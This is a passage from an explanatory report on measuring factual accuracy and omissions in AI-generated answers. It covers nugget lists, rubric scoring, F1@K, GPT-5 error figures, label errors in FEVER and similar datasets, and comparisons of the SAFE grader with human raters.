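4. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

An answer that contains three of a list's six vital nuggets in full and a fourth in part scores 50%, no matter how many non-vital nuggets it includes.

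The list of facts an answer should contain, called "nuggets", depends on who writes it. According to *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), a model working alone produced about 18 nuggets per question, while people who wrote or edited the lists ended up with about 14 and labelled fewer as vital. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) reports that fully automatic and mostly manual scoring ranked the competing systems similarly but disagreed substantially on individual questions. Automatic lists may be good enough for comparing systems, but they are a weak guide to whether a particular answer left something out.

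HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 invented health conversations, grades answers with rubrics, lists of criteria that clinicians wrote for each conversation. A criterion might require the answer to tell the user when to seek urgent care. Each criterion adds points for good content or subtracts them for bad content.

Even a good answer may miss many of the criteria in a rubric. DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the "ideal" answers that came with 1,281 HealthBench conversations. By its grading, 77% of the answers met fewer than three-quarters of the criteria that earn points. The ideal answers may have left a lot out, the clinicians may have listed more in the rubrics than an answer needs, or the grader may have been too strict. A low rubric score alone therefore doesn't show that an answer is unsafe.

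Points are supposed to reflect importance, but they made little difference here. The scores correlated at 0.993 with scores that gave every criterion equal weight. Even with a correlation that high across many answers, there can be a few whose only missing item was the important one.

### A target number of facts

Writing a list for every question is expensive. The researchers who built SAFE, one of the splitting methods compared earlier, proposed a cheaper measure that replaces the list with a number, K. This is how many supported facts a user is assumed to want. For an answer with S supported and N unsupported facts,

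P = S / (S + N)

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

P is precision, the only thing FActScore measures. R is recall, which rises with each supported fact until the answer has K of them. An answer with no supported facts scores zero.

The choice of K can decide which of two answers is better.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported facts (S) | 18 | 48 |
| Unsupported facts (N) | 2 | 12 |
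| Precision | 90% | 80% |
| Recall if K = 15 | 100% | 100% |
| **F1 if K = 15** | **95%** | **89%** |
| Recall if K = 60 | 30% | 80% |
| **F1 if K = 60** | **45%** | **80%** |

The short answer scores higher for any K up to 20, and the long one scores higher from 21 upwards. Nothing in the answers determines which K is right, because someone who wants a quick summary would choose a different value from someone writing a report.

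No value of K makes the score reflect importance, because every supported fact counts the same. Suppose one reply to the warfarin user gives ten true facts about ibuprofen but no warning, while another gives five true facts, including the warning. The reply without the warning scores higher whenever K is above 5. If K is 10, for example, it scores 100% and the other scores 67%. If K is 5 or less, they tie.

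### Fewer errors and fewer facts in GPT-5

A developer can lower a model's error rate by having it say less. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) compares two GPT-5 models with the models they replaced, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access graded the claims. The figures in the table's last column are approximate and are calculated from the other two columns.

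| Model | Incorrect claims | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5-main, its successor | 9.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5-thinking, its successor | 4.5% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

GPT-5-main made about 0.4 fewer incorrect claims per answer than GPT-4o, but also 0.9 fewer correct ones. GPT-5-thinking had a better tradeoff, with about 0.8 fewer incorrect claims than o3 and 0.5 fewer correct ones. If each model's averages are treated as a single answer, GPT-5-main scores higher than GPT-4o when K is 5 (95% to 93%) and lower when K is 10 (71% to 76%).

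OpenAI gives the number of correct claims in a chart, but its discussion covers only the errors. GPT-5-main's smaller number of correct claims could mean that it left out things users needed, or that it cut padding. Only a list of what each answer should have contained could show which. Publishing both figures still lets readers see that part of an improvement in accuracy may come from shorter or less detailed answers.

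### How many omissions people catch

People miss many omissions, but it is less clear that they miss more omissions than errors. The most direct comparison comes from a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed them. The medical reference service epocrates reports in a summary that between 13 and 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors.

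*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that doctors catch omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But the experiment used only four faulty drafts, so one unusually easy or hard case could hide a real difference.

People also miss errors that are visible in the text. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of labels for medical answers, finds that individual annotators often overlooked factual errors that an adjudicator later confirmed. A low detection rate for omissions therefore does not by itself show that people miss them because the information is absent.

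*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on omissions and unsupported statements in AI-written medical summaries. Two clinicians separately marked important sentences in the original document that were missing from the summary, and sentences in the summary that the original didn't support. The table gives their agreement as an F1 score, calculated by treating one clinician's marks as the answer key for the other's.

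| Documents | Agreement on omissions | Agreement on unsupported sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 15 notes on doctor's appointments | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 16 summaries of hospital stays | 0.85 | 0.44 |

The clinicians agreed less on omissions than on unsupported sentences in the first set, and more in the second. The agreement score of 0.44 for unsupported sentences in the hospital summaries is unreliable because such sentences were rare. One clinician marked 12 and the other six, with four in common.

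For the appointment notes, the clinicians agreed well on which sentences were important (0.91) and which were absent from the summary (0.93). They agreed less on omissions because a sentence had to be both important and absent to count as one, so a disagreement about either could change the result.

Agreement also does not show how many omissions people find in normal use. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians review summaries and highlight important content that was missing. Without assistance, they highlighted an average of 50.4% of the known omissions and spent about 11 minutes per summary. GPT-5 had labeled the omissions using a human-written summary as a guide, so the clinicians may have considered some of the "missed" items unimportant.

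All of these clinicians had the original document, so any omitted information had to be in it. Raters of ordinary AI answers have the whole web to consider. They would probably find a smaller share of the omissions and agree less about them, but neither Bedi and colleagues nor Fox and colleagues tested this.

### Crowd judgments of coverage

Crowd workers can judge which of two answers covers more, an easier task than identifying what is missing. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, studied this with 65 topics from the 2024 TREC competition. They recruited 420 workers through Prolific, and five of them compared each pair of answers on seven qualities. To compare coverage, workers judged which answer addressed more aspects of the topic and which explained things in more detail.

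| | Breadth | Detail | Average of all seven qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, all workers | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Krippendorff's alpha without the least competent workers | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Agreement on coverage was low but above the study's average. Leaving out about a quarter of the workers raised it considerably. Part of that rise was to be expected, because the software estimated each worker's competence from how well their choices matched other people's.

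The researchers did not ask workers about factual correctness, because judging it would require comparing each answer closely with its sources. The study therefore can't show whether workers agree more on coverage than on errors. Workers who compare answers can also miss an omission that the answers share. If two replies to the warfarin user both recommend ibuprofen without a warning, a worker can correctly choose the more detailed one and never notice that the warning is missing.

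Scoring answers one at a time didn't work better. Workers' ratings on a four-point scale had an alpha between 0.21 and 0.23 for both coverage questions, even after the same correction for competence.

### Whose list to use

Experts often disagree about which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that looks for omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two doctors independently reviewed the software's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one doctor considered 141 of the 250 suggestions clinically meaningful omissions, but both accepted only 71. When one doctor accepted a suggestion, the other also accepted it about two-thirds of the time.

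These doctors only had to accept or reject suggestions. People who write lists from scratch would probably differ more, because each can also fail to think of something. DeLucia and colleagues provide indirect evidence by comparing clinicians' explanations with those of language models. When both had called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission 24.6% of the time, partly overlapped 45.2%, and gave entirely different reasons 30.2%.

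In one answer, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model's explanation pointed to a missing list of symptoms and conditions that would make exercise unsafe. Both seem reasonable. If a developer recorded only the verdict "incomplete", the clinician and the model would appear to agree, and nobody would know which warning to add. Another language model compared the explanations, so the percentages may be somewhat off. Two clinicians might also agree more often than a clinician and a model.

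An existing expert document can be an incomplete list, because experts leave things out too. Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 98 doctor-written notes from two public datasets with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. In the first dataset, 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts. An AI summary scored against such a note gets no credit for including a fact the doctor left out and no penalty for omitting it.

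The finding probably overstates how bad the notes are. Doctors leave out details on purpose to keep notes short, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is stricter than good clinical practice. They also have a commercial interest, since they run an automated judge of this kind.

Grading the items by importance adds disagreement. In the same study, two language models graded how serious it would be to omit particular details, and their kappa was only 0.18 without written criteria. A different pair of models, using written criteria, reached 0.66 on a larger set. Two clinicians then each applied the criteria to a separate set of real findings. They matched the existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

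Written criteria can also be simple. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors recorded accidental omissions separately from other errors and rated each one from 0 to 5 by how much it could harm the patient if uncorrected. A developer could use a form like this to find the warfarin omission among hundreds of harmless ones, which would not be possible with only a count of missing facts.

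### Listing the facts before reading the answer

A rater can look for omissions by first listing what the answer needs and then checking for each item, instead of asking "Is anything missing?" Fox and colleagues tested this approach on language models. They built pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one change. In some pairs they removed a fact, and in others they added or altered something.

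Eight versions of an ordinary AI judge read the consultation transcript and a note, then gave a verdict or a score. When something had been added or altered, the flawed note scored below the correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When something had been left out, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing would produce 50%. Rewording the instructions or asking the judge several times made little difference.

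Listing the facts first helped. The table shows how often each method flagged a note when it saw only that note and the transcript.

| Method | Notes with an omission | Complete notes, flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge that gave a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps: list the facts, then check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt with the same procedure | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The one-prompt method also gave the model more room to reason, which may explain some of its advantage. It still missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions. Both methods also failed when the removed fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when a doctor's conclusion mentioned a finding that had been removed from the examination section.

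Fox and colleagues did not try the procedure on human raters, who may gain less from it if they really do catch omissions as often as errors. But it takes little effort to try. For the knee question, a rater could read only the question, search for "painkillers with warfarin", and note the bleeding risk before opening the answer. A rater who reads the answer first is more likely to search for "ibuprofen for knee pain" and find pages that confirm the answer.

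## Errors in the labels of claim-verification datasets

Researchers train and test fact-checking models on datasets of raters' verdicts. If a rater missed evidence, the dataset contains a wrong verdict, and later users rarely notice. The best-documented case is FEVER, a large 2018 dataset whose creators checked its quality in several ways.

### Building FEVER

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes how 50 trained workers produced 185,445 claims in two stages. In the first, a worker read a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims that each contained one piece of information. The worker then altered the claims by rewording or negating them, replacing part of them with something similar or dissimilar, or making them more specific or more general. For example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" could become "Barack Obama visited France".

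In the second stage, workers who knew the page but not the original sentence labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also had to select the sentences that justified the verdict. The researchers advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim.

| Check | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five workers label the same claims | 7,506 claims | Fleiss' kappa of 0.6841 |
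| Expert annotators search all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit | 1% of the data | 95.42% of the sentences that workers chose were valid evidence, but workers found only 72.36% of the valid sentences |
| The researchers check labels and evidence themselves | 227 examples | 91.2% correct |

Most of the faulty examples in the last check had the right label but too little evidence. Only four of the 227 labels (1.8%) were wrong.

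That figure is hard to reconcile with the kappa. If the 7,506 claims had the same mix of labels as FEVER's training data, two workers agreed on about 81% of them. If each claim has only one correct label, the 19% disagreement rate implies that individual workers were wrong at least 9% of the time. Some claims may have two defensible labels, however. The researchers may also have missed errors, because a reviewer of a "not enough info" label will seldom find overlooked evidence without repeating the whole search.

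### What "not enough information" can mean

In FEVER, one sentence from Wikipedia can justify the label "supported", but "not enough info" was meant for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle, which no worker can establish in three minutes. The interface also displayed only the introductory sections of pages, so workers would not see a fact that appeared further down.

A worker might choose "not enough info" because no evidence exists, because they failed to find it, or because they found some but considered it too weak. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer seems to refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", but Thorne and colleagues told workers to choose "not enough info" because people can have two nationalities.

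Workers found 72% of the evidence, but missing some evidence does not always make a label wrong. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert listed 34 additional sentences, mostly about individual films, and a worker needed only one to label the claim. However, if only one sentence settles a claim, a worker who misses it will give the wrong label.

Later users cannot easily check FEVER's "not enough info" labels because, as *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) notes, the dataset records no evidence for them. Thorne and colleagues therefore had to supply substitute evidence to train their own model on these claims. They paired each claim with either a random Wikipedia sentence or one from the most closely related page. The version trained on random sentences learned to recognise irrelevant text, but not text that is relevant and still insufficient. It gave the right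 label with the right evidence for 23.5% of claims, compared with 32.6% for the other version.

Computer searches found some of the missing evidence. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 cases in which their program had given a wrong label or wrong evidence, and in 22% of them the program had found evidence the workers had missed. After a competition based on the dataset, volunteers began checking the evidence the competing systems had returned. When *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) appeared, they had covered 618 of the 18,846 claims on which at least one system had failed.

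The same label causes trouble in other datasets:

- In *AmbiFC* (2021), a dataset of ambiguous claims, 83% of the recorded disagreements were between "neutral" and one of the other two labels. Only 17% were between "supported" and "refuted".
- *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) reports a kappa of 0.65 on whether one sentence follows from another and 0.62 on whether it contradicts it, but 0.44 on whether it does neither.
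- For *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for tracing unsupported statements in AI-generated text, the researchers replaced some of the annotators' labels with their own, in part because annotators had missed evidence.

For *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues had two annotators search PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, for evidence on 1,448 medical claims from Twitter. The annotators marked a claim "unverifiable" if they still had no evidence after refining their search for three minutes, and were asked how much they trusted that label. They gave it to 447 claims (31%). They were confident that evidence existed for about a fifth of these and that none existed for about a quarter, and they could not tell for the rest, but a dataset with only the label would not record these differences.

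Supplying the pages in advance does not remove the problem. Niwa and colleagues gave their raters an average of 9.4 candidate pages per claim, and only two claims had none, but 29% of the claims were still labelled "NotEnoughInfo". The study excluded PDF files because long documents take too long to read, so some of the missing evidence may be in official reports published as PDFs.

Automatic graders can also mislabel claims, especially when they mark them "unsupported". In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two researchers independently checked a grader's labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

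### Guessable, ambiguous and outdated claims

Even a dataset with correct labels can be a poor test if a model can guess the labels from the claims alone. People asked to write false claims often just add a negation. Thorne and colleagues noticed this during trials and redesigned the form for writing claims to discourage it, but the pattern remained. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) found that negative phrasing was strongly associated with the "refuted" label, regardless of the evidence.

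In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model that saw only FEVER's claims chose the right label 61.5% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. With the evidence, it reached 88.9%. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* introduced new pairs of claims and evidence in which the wording no longer gave away the verdict. On these pairs, the accuracy of an existing FEVER model fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

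Ambiguous claims have no single right label. FEVER's workers removed 6.6% of the claims, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered", as too vague, but other ambiguous claims are harder to spot. Thorne and colleagues discuss "David Beckham was with United", which a football fan will take to mean Manchester United, although many other organisations have "United" in their names. Asking annotators whether they are sure can help find such claims. In *VeriTrail*, agreement (alpha) dropped to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator reported uncertainty.

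Labels also go out of date. FEVER's labels are based on a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia, and its guidelines include the example claim that India shares a border with the world's most populous country. That country was China at the time, but India has since overtaken it, so a model that searches today's web should reject the claim. Niwa and colleagues avoid this problem by dating their labels. It could otherwise affect many of their claims, because 46% of the 85 questions behind them have answers that can change.

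### How many labels are wrong

Two relabelling studies estimate how common bad labels are. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, each with a document and a statement that the document either supports or doesn't. They proceeded as follows:

1. Four language models judged every example. In 40% of cases, at least one disagreed with the human label.
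2. Other language models reviewed the reasoning behind those verdicts, and the researchers kept the 344 examples where it seemed sound.
3. Two of the researchers examined each of the 344, taking about four minutes per example.

Two reviewers found that 117 of the 1,749 labels (6.7%) were wrong and another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. The models were at fault in the other 68 examples reviewed. These judgments were difficult, and the reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples.

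The most common cause of ambiguity was a document that gave incomplete or indirect information, which accounted for 38% of the cases. In 30%, the wording had more than one meaning. The verdict depended on outside knowledge in 20%, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United, and on numerical precision in another 10%, such as whether "1000" matches "1000.3".

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples reduced the number of "not attributable" labels by about a fifth and slightly increased the number of "attributable" ones. The original labellers had therefore missed support more often than they had labelled unsupported claims as supported, which fits the pattern in FEVER.

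In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) sampled 160 examples from each of four datasets. Whenever a group of language models disagreed with an example's original label, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing either label.

| Dataset | What people had judged | Wrong labels in the sample | Lower bound for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
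| PAWS | Whether two sentences mean the same | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| VitaminC | Claims against Wikipedia passages | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| MNBM | News summaries against articles | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Chatbot replies against a source text | 21.2% | 15.8% |

Both studies probably undercount errors. People re-examined a label only if a model had flagged it, so wrong labels that no model flagged stayed in place. Seo and colleagues had also discarded about 42% of their original material because a language model classified the statements as unverifiable or ambiguous when read alone.

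The same procedure favours language models in any later comparison, because a correction can turn a model's apparent mistake into a right answer, while mistakes that the models share with the original labellers go undetected. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models they had used for screening. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because other language models may reason in similar ways.

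### Agreement in different settings

Published agreement figures for this kind of work range from almost none to substantial. *A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking* (Hanselowski, Stab and colleagues, 2019) used 6,422 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Crowd workers judged the stance of each passage Snopes had quoted (whether it agreed with the claim, refuted it or did neither), then selected the sentences that served as evidence.

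| Task | Evidence | Whose verdicts the researchers compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanselowski and colleagues: stance | Supplied | Two groups of crowd workers | 0.70 |
| Hanselowski and colleagues: selecting evidence | Supplied | Two groups of crowd workers | 0.55 |
| Thorne and colleagues: labelling FEVER claims | Workers searched Wikipedia | Five individuals | 0.68 |
| Wührl and colleagues: medical claims, lay people | They searched PubMed | Nine individuals | 0.24 |
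| Wührl and colleagues: medical claims, people with a medical background | They searched PubMed | Ten individuals | 0.22 |
| Nahum and colleagues: four datasets | Supplied | Three individuals | 0.07 |

This table does not rank how good the workers were, because the studies measured agreement in different ways. For the stance task, Hanselowski and colleagues had at least six workers judge each passage, split them at random into two groups, and compared the merged verdicts of the two groups. Merging cancels many individual mistakes before agreement is measured. In Wührl and colleagues' data, individual participants agreed at 0.22 to 0.24, but kappa between the majority verdicts of the lay and medical groups was 0.65 on the same claims.

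Merging is only part of the explanation, because two experts who each labelled 200 of the Snopes passages also had a kappa of 0.7. They were given the passages, whereas Wührl and colleagues' participants had to find an article first, and people who find different articles can reasonably reach different verdicts. Kappa also depends on the number of labels and how often people use each one. Nahum and colleagues deliberately recruited workers with minimal qualifications, which helps explain the very low agreement they found.

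The medical comparison used only ten claims, so the gap of 0.02 between lay people and experts is too small to mean anything. Working conditions also differed, as the lay people were computational linguistics students working on site, while the experts worked online through Prolific. The experts may have been more accurate. By majority vote, they found support for two claims that the students had called unverifiable, and the groups agreed on the other eight.

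### Random errors and shared bias

A majority vote corrects mistakes that raters make separately, but not the ones they share. If three raters each mislabel 10% of claims independently, the vote is wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of claims. If all three mislabel the same 10%, the vote is wrong on 10%.

In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) looked for errors that crowd workers share. They had workers rate political statements that professional fact-checkers had already judged, and converted all the ratings to a scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true). On average, the 302 workers who finished the task rated statements 0.33 higher than the professionals did. Some of this gap could come from the conversion, because the workers and the professionals had used different scales. In an earlier set of ratings, from 200 workers, the gap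 was 0.32 in the same direction.

Workers also overestimated the truth of a statement more when they liked the person who had made it, with a correlation of 0.25. A mixed group can partly cancel out this bias because some members will like a politician whom others dislike, but adding more workers does not cancel out a general tendency to believe statements. Trusting the most confident workers would not help either, because their judgments were further from the professionals' verdicts than those of other workers. The researchers found no clear evidence that workers favoured statements from their own party.

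Several workers can also miss the same evidence. If the only relevant sentence is far down a long page, most workers with a three-minute limit will miss it and choose "not enough info".

### How wrong labels change a score

The effect of random label errors on a test score is easy to calculate when there are only two labels. Let a be the share of claims that a checker really judges correctly, and e the share of labels that are wrong. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the errors in the labels,

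measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

A checker that is right 95% of the time, tested on a dataset with 10% wrong labels, scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. The first term covers claims where both the checker and the label are right. The second covers claims where both are wrong, which count as correct because, with only two options, two wrong answers must match. A perfect checker would score 90% on the same dataset.

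Independent label errors bring two checkers' scores closer together without changing their expected order. If 10% of the labels are wrong, checkers that are right 95% and 90% of the time score 86% and 82%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, so chance is more likely to reverse the order on a small test set.

Label errors can change the ranking of checkers much more if one checker makes the same mistakes as the labellers. Suppose 1,000 claims are labelled true or false, and 100 of the labels are wrong. A checker that is right on 95% of both the correctly and the wrongly labelled claims matches 860 labels, so it scores 86%. A second checker is also right on 95% of the 900 correctly labelled claims, but it repeats the labellers' error on half of the other 100. It is right on 90.5% of all the claims and also matches 90.5% of the labels, so it scores higher than the more accurate checker.

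Something like this seems to have happened in Nahum and colleagues' study. They tested general-purpose language models and two smaller models that they had trained on the original labels of other examples from the same four datasets. The last column gives the formula's result for each model, based on its accuracy on the corrected labels and the average error rate of 13.1% across the four samples.

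| Model | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on corrected labels | Original-label accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 83% | 74% |
| PaLM2 | 71% | 81% | 73% |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on the datasets | 76% | 73% | 67% |
| A version of DeBERTa-v3 with earlier training on a similar task | 87% | 87% | 77% |

GPT-4 and PaLM2 scored about what the formula predicts. The two trained models scored nine or ten points higher on the original labels than it predicts, which suggests that they had learned the labellers' mistakes along with the task. On a related measure that the researchers used for ranking, correcting the labels moved DeBERTa-v3 from second place to eighth out of nine, and GPT-4 from third to first. The exact changes are uncertain because GPT-4 and PaLM2 were among the models used to choose which labels to re-examine.

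Seo and colleagues found a smaller change of the same kind. After they corrected the labels and removed ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth among nine models.

Cleaning the training data can recover part of the performance lost to label errors. When Nahum and colleagues reversed or removed the training labels that conflicted with language models' most confident predictions, the models trained on the cleaned data improved by up to 4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen labels did not help.

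Corrections do not always reach the people who use the data. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, notes that developers of new benchmarks often copy labels from older ones, including the errors, which can also end up in the data used to train reward models. He used a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspicious items in a range of benchmarks, and 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. A developer could therefore find many of the errors by having people recheck a small part of a dataset before reusing it.

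## Crowd workers compared with search-using language models

Some developers now use factuality graders instead of human raters because the graders are much cheaper. Whether that is safe depends on how accurate the graders are and which people they replace. Comparing the graders' verdicts with human labels doesn't settle this, because human labels also contain errors, so a disagreement doesn't show which verdict is wrong.

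### From an answer to a verdict

The best-known grader is SAFE, from Google DeepMind. Suppose it receives an answer that includes the sentence "It has about 20 calories per tablespoon." It would work roughly like this:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims and rewrites each one to stand alone, as in "Honey has about 20 calories per tablespoon."
2. It sets aside claims that are irrelevant to the question.
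3. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query, reads the short extracts on the results page, and searches again if it needs more evidence.
4. It decides whether the extracts support the claim. If they give a figure of over 60 calories, the claim is not supported.

Other graders change some of these steps. In one set of GPT-5 tests, OpenAI had its o3 model list the relevant claims in an answer, then gave them in batches of ten to another copy of o3, which browsed the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built for long research reports, reads the whole report for context and searches inside documents for details instead of relying on search extracts.

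### SAFE against human raters

In 2024, the DeepMind researchers compared SAFE's verdicts with human labels on about 16,000 facts. The verdicts matched the labels 72% of the time, according to VentureBeat. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It also cost about one-twentieth as much as the human raters. The researchers concluded that language models can rate facts at a "superhuman" level.

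Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of inflated claims about AI, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. He compared the label to calling chess software from 1985 superhuman. A fair test of the claim would have compared the model with professional fact-checkers.

The human labels came from raters in Min and colleagues' FActScore study. These raters had fact-checking experience and earned at least $15 an hour, so "underpaid crowd worker" is not quite accurate, but they had less than half a minute per fact. The result is better described as a language model outperforming experienced people who had little time.

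### What 76 out of 100 disagreements can show

SAFE's overall accuracy depends on three numbers. Let a be the share of facts on which SAFE and the raters agreed, w the share of those agreed labels that are wrong, and q the share of disagreements in which SAFE was right. Then

accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)q.

With a = 0.72 and q = 0.76, SAFE's accuracy is about 93% if every agreed label is right and about 90% if 5% of them are wrong. The table also gives the raters' accuracy, on the generous assumption that they were right whenever they disagreed with SAFE and SAFE was wrong.

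| | All agreed labels right | 5% of agreed labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 93.3% | 89.7% |
| Human raters | 78.7% | 75.1% |
| Difference | 14.6 points | 14.6 points |

The difference stays the same because an error that both sides make lowers both scores equally. Reviewing disagreements can therefore show which side is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is. To find that out, researchers would also have to check a sample of the labels on which both sides agreed.

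The sample of 100 adds uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval for q of about 67% to 83%. If all the agreed labels are right, that interval puts SAFE's accuracy between 91% and 95% and its lead over the raters between about 9 and 19 percentage points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lead.

A bigger uncertainty is who judged the 100 cases and what evidence they used, since VentureBeat's account includes neither detail. If the judges knew which verdicts were SAFE's, or started from the pages SAFE had found, they could have favoured SAFE without meaning to.

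Min and colleagues' raters checked facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web. If a fact was true but missing from Wikipedia, a rater who followed the instructions would mark it "not supported", and a judge with access to the whole web would count that as a human error. Some of SAFE's 76 wins may therefore come from a different definition of "supported" rather than better checking.

### How much the choice of people matters

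The same model can seem better than people or mediocre, depending on whom researchers hire for the comparison. For *LONGEVAL*, a study of how people check long summaries, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) gave two groups a hiring test. Candidates read a summary of a science fiction story and judged whether the story supported a highlighted clause. The researchers had put an error into half of the clauses, for example by negating them or swapping a name.

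| | Mechanical Turk workers | Upwork freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection before the test | Amazon's "Master's" qualification and an approval rate of at least 90% | Professional writing experience |
| Accuracy | 62% | 90% |
| Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. The Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as someone who knew the answer for a quarter of the clauses and guessed the rest, while the freelancers did as well as someone who knew it for four-fifths. A model with 80% accuracy would have scored 18 points higher than the Mechanical Turk workers and 10 points lower than the freelancers.

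The test measured careful reading rather than searching, because the candidates had the full story. The stories in this collection average about 5,200 words, so a worker who skimmed could easily miss the relevant passage. The gap could be larger or smaller on a web search task. The result still shows that a human accuracy figure means little unless the study also reports who the humans were.

### Errors planted in one of two answers

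Researchers who plant errors themselves don't need a judge to find them. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 factual questions. They put one to three wrong names, dates or numbers into one answer of each pair and corrected any obvious errors in the other. In one pair, the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys in one answer and eight in the other.

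Three non-expert annotators and several AI judges chose the better answer in each pair. Some of the AI judges could use a fact-checking tool based on SAFE. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Judge | Chose the answer without planted errors |
|---|---|
| People, ignoring ties | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o with a short prompt | 63% |
| The same, with the search tool | 81% |
| GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% |
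| The same, with the search tool | 80% |

The crowd workers called 18% of the pairs a tie. Their score falls to about 72% if a tie counts as half right, and to 63% if it counts as a miss. One answer in every pair was worse, so a tie was never the correct verdict in this test, though a rater who can't find the error may be right to say so.

With 100 pairs, a score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 87%, so the search tool's lead over the crowd workers when ties are ignored could be due to chance. Search also added only two points once GPT-4o had the detailed prompt, which asked it to write its own answer first and compare. Much of the apparent benefit of searching could therefore come simply from making the model think about the facts.

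Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o OpenAI's standard search and code tools without their step-by-step procedure. It did no better than without tools, and with the detailed prompt it often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

The test probably overstates how well models would do on real answers. People made up the planted errors, so GPT-4o could often recognise them from memory. A real error in an AI answer may be something the model learned as fact, and a similar model judging the answer may have learned it too.

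### How OpenAI checked its grader for GPT-5

OpenAI used a grader to measure GPT-5's error rates on real ChatGPT prompts. To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims it had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI says a manual inspection of the disagreements showed that the grader tends to find more real errors than people do, but gives no counts.

Without those counts, the 75% agreement rate is compatible with very different levels of accuracy. Assuming all the agreed labels are right, the grader's accuracy would be 90% if it was right in 60% of the disagreements and 97.5% if it was right in 90%. The check also covered only claims the grader had extracted, so it could not reveal claims the grader had missed.

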